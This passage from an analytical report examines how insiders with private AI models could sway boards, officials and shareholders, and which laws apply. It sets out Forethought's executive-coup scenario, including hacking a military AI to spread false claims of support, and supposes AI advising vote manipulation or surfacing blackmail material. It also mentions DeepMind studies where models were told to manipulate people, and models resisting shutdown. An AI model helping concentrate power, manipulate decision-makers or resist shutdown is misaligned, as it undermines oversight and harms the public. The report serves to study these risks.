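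Discussion can also expose a persuader who gives directors different reasons for the same plan, because they can compare what they heard. Hagey describes a director finding out that management had told the board something wrong. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

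### When founders hold the votes

Executives who control enough votes do not have to persuade anyone. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, a company of its seven co-founders held a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that owners of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%, and that the company cannot dilute the special share by issuing more stock. If the founders agree on a proposal in such a vote, it passes even if every outside shareholder opposes it, whatever AI either side uses.

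Persuasion still matters among the founders. If a majority of them cannot agree, the special share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. An opponent who persuaded a few founders to oppose a plan could therefore let ordinary shareholders decide the outcome.

The founders' share, however, decides the election of only three of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose share has no claim on profits, elects the other four. If the founders' three directors backed a plan that the founders wanted, they would still need a vote from one of the trust's four, as the chief executive does in the board example. Directors whom the founders elect may also vote against them.

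An insider who wanted to influence the trust would have few people to persuade. It had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and the trustees choose new members by majority vote, so three people could decide who joined. One of the four, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, presumably has long experience of people trying to influence him.

Minor procedural rules can affect who wins a board vote. In October 2026, before the stock sale, one of the trust's seats on Anthropic's board was vacant and the chief executive could break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. On that six-member board, the chief executive and one ally could win a vote by persuading just one other director, because the chief executive could break the 3–3 tie. Nothing suggests that anyone left the seat empty for this reason.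 But if an executive asked an AI how to win a vote, it might recommend delaying an appointment instead of trying to persuade a fourth director.

### A rival with its own AI

Forethought warns that an AI company whose private models are far enough ahead of its rivals' could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or even sabotaging them.

In three months, a rival that is three months behind will have a model as good as the one that produced the leader's plan today, and can use it to look for flaws in that plan. The leader will have a newer model by then, but may already be committed to the plan. Private advice is therefore most useful for moves that a company can finish quickly or that a rival cannot undo.

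A company that predicts a shortage of computing capacity three months before its rival can sign a long contract first and leave the rival to pay more or wait. It still needs the money for the contract, and a supplier that knows both companies want the capacity can make them bid against each other.

Hiring a rival's researchers is also quick, but the rival has better data about them. If a company makes offers to 20 researchers and each has a 20% chance of accepting, it can expect to hire four. If AI helps it tailor the offers and raises the chance to 25%, it can expect five. But the rival knows who has asked for a raise or quarreled with a manager, and its own AI can use this to suggest whom to pay more before the offers arrive. If both companies use AI well, the researchers may gain more than either company.

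Secrets can also matter more than a better model for timing decisions. A company that wants to release a model a week before its rival would gain more from the rival's leaked schedule than from an excellent forecast.

New regulation usually takes long enough for rivals to respond. If one company makes a misleading technical claim, its rivals have the experts and the AI to rebut it. This protection is weaker when the leading companies want the same rule, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with government reviews of new models. The rule's opponents would then be smaller firms and the public, who have weaker models and less access to officials.

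### A head of state with exclusive access

In Forethought's scenario of an "executive coup", a head of state goes through five steps:

1. The leader puts all frontier AI development under one government agency, citing national security.
2. The leader gains exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman abilities in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
3. The leader's party wins elections by landslides, using carefully targeted messages.
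4. The leader uses AI to watch the population, take selected opponents to court and carry out a devastating cyberattack. The leader then blames the attack on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.
5. With few effective checks left, the leader dissolves the legislature and replaces it.

The leader has to complete step 1, taking over several rich companies, without the advantage it would bring. The takeover would require money and legal authority, and during it the companies and the legislature could still use AI as good as the leader's, or better. A war or a serious AI accident would probably help the leader more than good advice would.

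Step 2 would do the most damage to the opposition, because no competing company would be left to sell opponents comparable advice. Forethought therefore urges governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless necessary to reduce other risks. The engineers and officials who run the system might notice that the leader was misusing it, but the leader might have replaced many of them with AI.

Current evidence gives little reason to expect the landslides in step 3. A conversation with a chatbot moved support for American presidential candidates by only 2 to 3 points on an attitude scale, and such effects fade. Even if a leader could win over 3 of every 100 voters in an even race, the result would be 53% to 47%, which would not eliminate the opposition. But Forethought is writing about far more capable AI, and opponents without similar AI would find its persuasion harder to counter.

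Step 4 depends more on labor than on advice. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. With cheap AI labor, a leader could look for violations by everyone who had donated to the opposition, then prosecute only the people worth intimidating. Human employees might refuse or report such orders. The leader would not need better AI than the opposition, because the opposition cannot bring prosecutions. Courts would still have to hear the cases, but an investigation can frighten someone long before a trial.

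In step 5, soldiers, police and officials would have to cooperate or stand aside. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making success seem inevitable, which discourages resistance. Persuasive AI might help create that impression. In another of its scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that most military personnel consult, so that it tells them all at once that a coup has broad military support. Buying advice from several suppliers would make it harder to mislead everyone this way.

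### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, which had some of the world's best AI, was in a dispute with the US government, which had formal power over it. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the events. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon soon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

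February 24 was also the day Anthropic's staff could start using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The company so had a powerful private model at the height of the dispute, though nobody outside the company knows whether anyone asked it for advice. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company may have been willing to accept that loss to keep its restrictions, so the loss doesn't show that its strategy was bad.

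Anthropic's technical control over Claude counted against the company. The Pentagon cited its ability to change the model's safeguards and trained parameters. Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the legal definition depends on its actions, regardless of motive.

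Anthropic did better in San Francisco, where federal judge Rita Lin struck down a parallel designation under a different law in August. Lin called it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She described the government's record of its reasons as "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Washington case was still open in November, after Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since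 2018.

People who worry about the power of company executives may welcome the government's victory. The America First Policy Institute argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters stopped a few executives from deciding how the military may fight.

People who worry about heads of state may draw the opposite conclusion. Forethought recommends contract terms that stop governments from misusing AI, partly because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. But the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for keeping its terms, so it did not need to change them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

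### How well do the checks hold?

Skeptics point out that many people and institutions can block an insider group's plan. If a plan needs approval from a board, shareholders, a regulator and a court, and has an independent 60% chance with each, its chance of passing all four is

0.6⁴ = 13%.

Advice that raises each chance to 70% would raise the total to 24%. The plan would still fail about three times in four, but its chance of success would nearly double. Small gains add up when a plan has to pass several checks, and also when the same group can enter many contests.

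An adviser could also look for a way to avoid one of the checks. Avoiding one check that has a 60% chance of being passed would raise the overall chance of success from 13% to 22%, almost as much as making a better case at all four. For example, the bylaws might let management decide something that everyone assumed was up to the board, or a license might make a new approval unnecessary. Human lawyers look for such ways around the rules too, so AI would help most where the rules are too long for them to read in full.

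Distrust protects people only if they know when to be suspicious. A director may discount a message that obviously came from a machine, but an executive can use a model's advice and speak in their own words. Directors of an AI company should assume that management has help from the company's best models, but a supplier or a local official might not think of it.

Scarce attention can hurt either the insiders or the people they are trying to outmaneuver. A minister with ten minutes for a meeting cannot hear 37 factual claims, and an executive cannot carry out a hundred clever plans in a week. But busy people also miss things, such as a small amendment that favors one company.

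Opponents can also get their own advice, and a public model a few months behind the insiders' may be good enough to find the flaw in a plan, but only if someone shows it the plan. If management adds a change in voting rules to page 240 of the board papers, a director who asks a chatbot only about the budget may never learn of the change.

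## What do laws and company rules forbid?

Most laws on influence restrict lying, paying and threatening, but not honest argument, however skilled it is. Similarly, a court could treat management that discloses a change in voting rules on page 240 of the board papers very differently from management that omits the change and presents the plan as a budget matter. The first has told the directors about the change, though unhelpfully, while the second has misled them.

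A law against exceptional persuasion would be hard to enforce, because a judge can compare a statement with the facts or trace a payment but cannot easily decide that an argument was too good. Such a law would also apply to exceptional lawyers. An insider group that uses a private model to make true, well-chosen arguments at the right moment therefore usually breaks no law. It faces more legal risk if it repeats the inaccurate claims that persuasive models tend to make.

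An AI that reads years of a director's correspondence might also find an affair or a hidden debt. Threatening to reveal either unless the director votes yes would be blackmail, even if the idea came from the AI.

### Paying officials

US federal law punishes officials who sell their decisions, but the Supreme Court has narrowed what counts as a sale. Robert McDonnell, then governor of Virginia, and his wife Maureen accepted $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits from a businessman, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Prosecutors charged them with crimes including honest-services fraud, which means taking bribes or kickbacks that cheat the public of an official's honest work. In 2016, the Court unanimously vacated the governor's conviction.

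The bribery case *McDonnell v. United States* depended on what an official has to give in return. SCOTUSblog summarizes the answer as a decision or action on something specific that involves a formal exercise of government power, so arranging a meeting is not enough.

A company with a persuasive private model may need only a meeting. Suppose the company pays a governor $100,000 to set up an hour with a regulator, then wins a permit with true arguments that the model prepared. If the governor only set up the meeting, the payment falls outside these federal crimes. But Covington's *The Supreme Court Redraws the Lines for Corruption Prosecutions* (2016) warns against exaggerating the ruling. The law still covers an official who takes a benefit in return for advising or pressuring someone else to act, and a jury might conclude that the $100,000 also paid for such advice or pressure. State gift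 rules could also forbid the payment.

In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against bribing state and local officials does not cover a reward for a past act if nobody agreed on it beforehand. While James Snyder was mayor of Portage, Indiana, the city bought $1.1 million worth of trash trucks from a local company, which paid him $13,000 the following year (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Snyder v. United States*, 2024). A different federal law still forbids such rewards to federal officials, and states can ban them as well.

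*US Supreme Court Holds That Federal Bribery Law Does Not Criminalize Gratuities* (Good, Junck and colleagues, 2024) describes *Snyder* as the latest in a series of rulings since at least 2010 that have gradually narrowed anti-corruption law. OpenJurist's automated citation tracking for *Snyder v. United States* (2024) lists no later decision that weakens the ruling. Good legal advice is worth more when guilt depends on the timing of a payment or the exact favor an official did, and a private model could supply that advice.

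### Talking to officials

The First Amendment protects the right of companies, as well as individuals, to petition the government. In a 1961 case, trucking companies sued a group of railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. The railroads had made the campaign look like the work of independent citizens' groups. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads, because antitrust law does not apply to attempts to influence legislation, even deceptive ones. A company could now run such a campaign far more cheaply with AI.

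A federal law makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something important to its work. But for lies to Congress, the law covers little more than official paperwork and committee investigations, so an executive who misleads a senator in an informal conversation probably does not break it.

Disclosure rules reveal little about lobbying with AI. The federal lobbying law does not cover AI software, and it counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their work for a client over three months. A chief executive who spends a few days a quarter in Washington would normally fall below that threshold, even though the executive may have the best AI and the easiest access to officials.

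### Misleading a board

Directors have more legal protection than senators do, because the executives who advise them are fiduciaries too. Executives owe loyalty to the company and must not deceive its board. Delaware courts have developed much of the American law on this, mostly in disputes over the sale of companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware.

*Delaware Court Applies Corwin to Dismiss Fiduciary Duty Claims* (Halper, Shriver and Boos, 2026) explains a legal theory called fraud on the board. Shareholders have to show both that an officer or director had a personal interest in the outcome and that this person misled the board, for example by withholding information important enough to matter to the directors' decision. They do not also have to prove that the board was doing its job badly.

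Halper and colleagues describe several cases in which judges found the accusations serious enough for the case to proceed. In one, a chief executive negotiating a merger allegedly did not tell the board that the other company had proposed a pay package worth up to nearly five times the executive's existing one. In another, over the sale of Columbia Pipeline, the chief financial officer allegedly gave the favored buyer 109 pages of confidential documents, along with talking points on how to convince the board. The chief executive then allegedly gave the board a misleading presentation.

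Those talking points are similar to the briefings a private model might write about each director. The complaint depended on executives secretly helping the other side in a negotiation while deceiving their own board, not on how persuasive the talking points were.

A November 2025 court decision shows how much an executive can do without breaking the law. Former shareholders of the drug company Paratek accused five officers of steering its sale to a buyer that suited them. The five held 80% of a $50 million bonus pool, and three could expect to keep their jobs. The judge assumed they had a conflict of interest but dismissed the case. Management had told a board committee about its early talks with the buyer more than six months before the merger agreement, and those talks had been general. Halper and colleagues still think management should probably have told the board sooner.

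Shareholders can sue officers for damages after a deal closes, as Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2021) explain in *Three Opinions on Fraud on the Board*. These suits sometimes succeed. In December 2024, Delaware's Supreme Court upheld part of a ruling against a founder and chief executive who had favored one private equity firm in a merger, as Mealey's reported in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Stockholder Damages After CEO Fast-Tracked Merger* (2024).

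The insiders' allies are harder to hold liable. In June 2025, the same court ruled that the buyer of Columbia Pipeline was not liable for helping the officers breach their duties, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Acquirer's Aiding and Abetting Liability*. An investor who profits when a chief executive deceives the board might likewise keep the profit.

In March 2025, Delaware also amended its law on transactions in which directors or officers have a personal interest, and Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review* calls the changes significant. Such a transaction is now easier to defend if disinterested directors or shareholders approve it after learning the material facts. Executives therefore gain more by winning an informed vote, and a persuasive model could help them do so honestly.

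The same law limited the records shareholders can normally demand before they sue, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. These would rarely include an executive's conversations with a private model. Shareholders might see those conversations only after a judge had allowed their case to proceed, but they might need the conversations to write a complaint strong enough to persuade the judge to allow it.

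### Meetings outside the boardroom

An executive may generally talk to directors one at a time. A Delaware judge discussed such conversations in an April 2026 ruling about the grocery chain Market Basket, whose board had fired its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. According to ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required*, Demoulas had resisted the board's oversight for years and once told it, "There's only one boss in the company."

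The judge held that directors may talk outside meetings with one another and with officers, shareholders and advisers, but they must report material information to the full board, which must have a real opportunity to discuss it. A chief executive could therefore still visit four doubtful directors separately.

The ruling also lets a board that suspects its chief executive prepare in private, just as the chief executive can. Demoulas argued that the directors had tricked him by concealing their plans until the meeting. The judge said surprise alone is allowed, and that trickery voids a board's action only if somebody lied to get a director to attend. The directors could also leave a colleague off a committee because they honestly and rationally believed that the colleague would pass sensitive information to Demoulas.

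### Asking the shareholders

Some decisions also need a shareholder vote. Before the vote, a publicly traded company sends shareholders a proxy statement explaining what they are voting on. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, forbids false or misleading material statements in this document. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest misleading.

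Honest disclosure can protect executives in court. In Delaware, if a fully informed majority of disinterested shareholders approves a merger without coercion, judges usually defer to the board's decision, unless they must apply their strictest standard of review. The judge in the Paratek case deferred to the board, and did not require the proxy statement to list which executives had attended each committee meeting or to explain every counteroffer.

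A company probably does not have to disclose that an AI drafted its merger proxy statement or chose the order of its arguments, because shareholders care more about whether the price is fair than about who wrote the sentences. But if the AI had also estimated that the company was worth twice the merger price, that estimate might well be material. No widely known ruling has settled when a private model's advice becomes material to shareholders.

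### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating persuasion itself. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this ban and added new ones on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The European Commission's guidelines, which appear in Sidley's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, break the ban into four conditions:

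1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behavior substantially, or have that effect. They must noticeably weaken the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

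All four conditions have to hold. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €1.4 billion.

The ban covers systems a company builds for its own use, so keeping a model private does not exempt it. The ban can also apply to a company outside Europe if people use the system's output in the EU. It does not apply to research and testing before a system enters use, or to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The second exemption depends on what the AI is used for, so an official who used AI to manipulate a legislature could not rely on it just by working for a defense ministry.

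The Commission does not ban personalization by itself. In its example, an AI uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages, and this counts as manipulation only when the influence goes far enough to cause significant harm. Ordinary persuasion is legal. The Commission describes it as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves. It also says that persuasion serves both sides' interests, while manipulation often benefits only the manipulator. The chief executive in the board example would find that test harder to meet, because they could make accurate arguments for a plan that mainly benefits management.

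The requirement of significant harm excludes much political persuasion. The Commission focuses mainly on physical, psychological and financial harm, though it allows that these can combine with wider harm to society. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. For example, a voter does not lose money or fall ill when a chatbot persuades them to switch parties. A director persuaded to give up a veto usually loses nothing either, but shareholders might lose money if the company then released a dangerous model.

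### Fake voices and faces

American laws on AI and elections mostly target fakes. More than half the states have passed laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two of California's. One required large platforms to block certain deceptive election content, which conflicted with a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted distributing such content, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment. The speech at stake included political parody.

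Phone calls face stricter rules. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing legal limits on calls with artificial voices cover voices made with AI. Callers generally need consent before using such a voice in a call to a mobile phone. The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in another case that trial judges in civil suits do not have to accept the agency's reading of the law behind those limits.

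None of these rules would have stopped the typed conversations in the persuasion experiments, where the AI changed people's minds without copying anyone's face or voice.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's safety framework used to rate how persuasive its models were, alongside dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. In April 2025, the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It said it would address the problem in other ways, including banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigating misuse.

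A usage policy is an agreement between a company and its customers. It can stop a lobbying firm from using ChatGPT to plan a campaign if OpenAI detects the use, but it does not by itself stop OpenAI's executives from asking an unreleased model how to defeat a bill. Such a policy could even add to the insiders' advantage, because it would restrict their opponents but not them.

By contrast, Google DeepMind began tracking the risk in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company's new category covered models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in important situations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still calls the category's threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold only if its manipulative abilities could reasonably be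 expected to add to harm on a severe scale.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the company's nine studies of this risk, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told AI models to manipulate people's choices, such as how to invest in a simulation or which dietary supplement to take. The models were least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A model's result on the investment test may therefore not show whether it would be dangerous in a boardroom.

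The framework provides little protection against insiders, for three reasons:

- **When the tests happen.** The company requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, though it may check earlier versions too. A model that nobody outside ever used would not trigger that requirement.
- **Which uses need safeguards.** For manipulation, the company has to reduce the risk of misuse only before external release. For models that greatly speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses inside the company, so it has shown that internal rules are possible.
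- **Who talks to the model.** The threshold concerns people whose beliefs change while they interact with the AI. A director who hears the model's arguments from the chief executive never interacts with it.

Google DeepMind considers misuse by its own staff and concludes that ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough at present. These controls may work well against a junior engineer, but senior executives usually have a say in who gets access. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

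Google DeepMind's threshold and tests were not designed for the situation in this example, because a single board vote would seldom count as severe harm. There is a reasonable case for the company's approach, since a framework for severe public dangers has to set priorities, and the company expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other kinds, leaving society time to respond.

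The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that the developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce. Its description of that risk includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers", which could cover a minister or a board, as well as large populations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Cooley, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since August 2026.

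The code also has a gap for private use. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models apply to models on the European market. Its preamble excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. An AI adviser that only executives could use might qualify for this exclusion. But many internal models are early versions of products the company later sells, so the developer would eventually have to assess them, though perhaps not before the board vote.

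California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk mainly as mass casualties or enormous property damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, so using a model to win a board vote would not qualify.

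### Truthful arguments to seven directors

Suppose the chief executive in the board example asks the unreleased model to write a separate argument for each of the four doubters, based on board minutes and past correspondence. Every statement is true, the executive hides nothing important, and nobody offers a payment or makes a threat. The executive then presents the arguments in person.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What could break it |
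|---|---|---|
| Bribery and honest-services law | No, nobody pays for a vote | Promising a director a consulting fee for voting yes |
| Lobbying disclosure | No, directors are not public officials | Leaving required information out of a report on lobbying legislators |
| Duty not to mislead the board | Yes, but the executive complies | Hiding a material fact while having a personal interest in the result |
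| SEC rule on proxy statements | No, shareholders are not voting | Misleading shareholders in a later vote |
| EU ban on manipulation | Only with a link to the EU, and probably not broken | Deception or manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm |
| Deepfake and phone-call rules | No, nothing is fake | Calling a director with a cloned voice |
| Usage policy for customers | No, the executive is not a customer | A customer using the product for something it prohibits |
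| Google DeepMind's manipulation safeguards | Not required for internal use, even at Google | Releasing a model above the threshold without them |

The executive breaks none of these rules, even if a private model doubles the chance of winning the vote.

Small changes to the example would make it harder to judge. Suppose the company's tests found that the new model greatly speeds up drug research but also helped testers break into a secure network in 3 of 50 attempts. The executive describes only the drug result to a director who cares about medicine, but gives a director who cares about security both results and a plan to reduce the danger. Each statement is true, but the first director may vote without knowing about the break-ins. If the executive would earn a bonus from the release and the board papers do not mention the break-ins, shareholders would have a plausible claim of fraud on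 the board. The claim would be much weaker if the papers explained the break-ins clearly.

The model's forecasts could create a similar problem. Suppose the executive asks what might go wrong, and the model gives a 35% chance that a regulator will sue. If the executive has a personal interest, keeping that forecast from the board might amount to withholding material information, particularly if the model had a good record. The duty to be honest with directors could therefore force insiders to share some of a private model's output, but it would also give a cautious executive a reason not to ask for such forecasts.

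In Europe, using personal correspondence could cause legal trouble even if the arguments were honest. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that data protection law separately requires companies to handle personal data fairly. A director in Paris might object that the company had used messages about last year's budget to build a psychological profile.

Enforcement may also come too late. The sale of Paratek closed in September 2023, and the judge decided the shareholders' case more than two years later. If a board gave up its veto because of a lie and the company released the model the following week, damages could compensate shareholders but would not undo the release.

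The four doubters are a majority of the seven directors, and Delaware gives directors broad rights to company information. They could therefore postpone the vote, without waiting for a court, until management gave them access to the same model, the questions the chief executive had asked it, and its answers.
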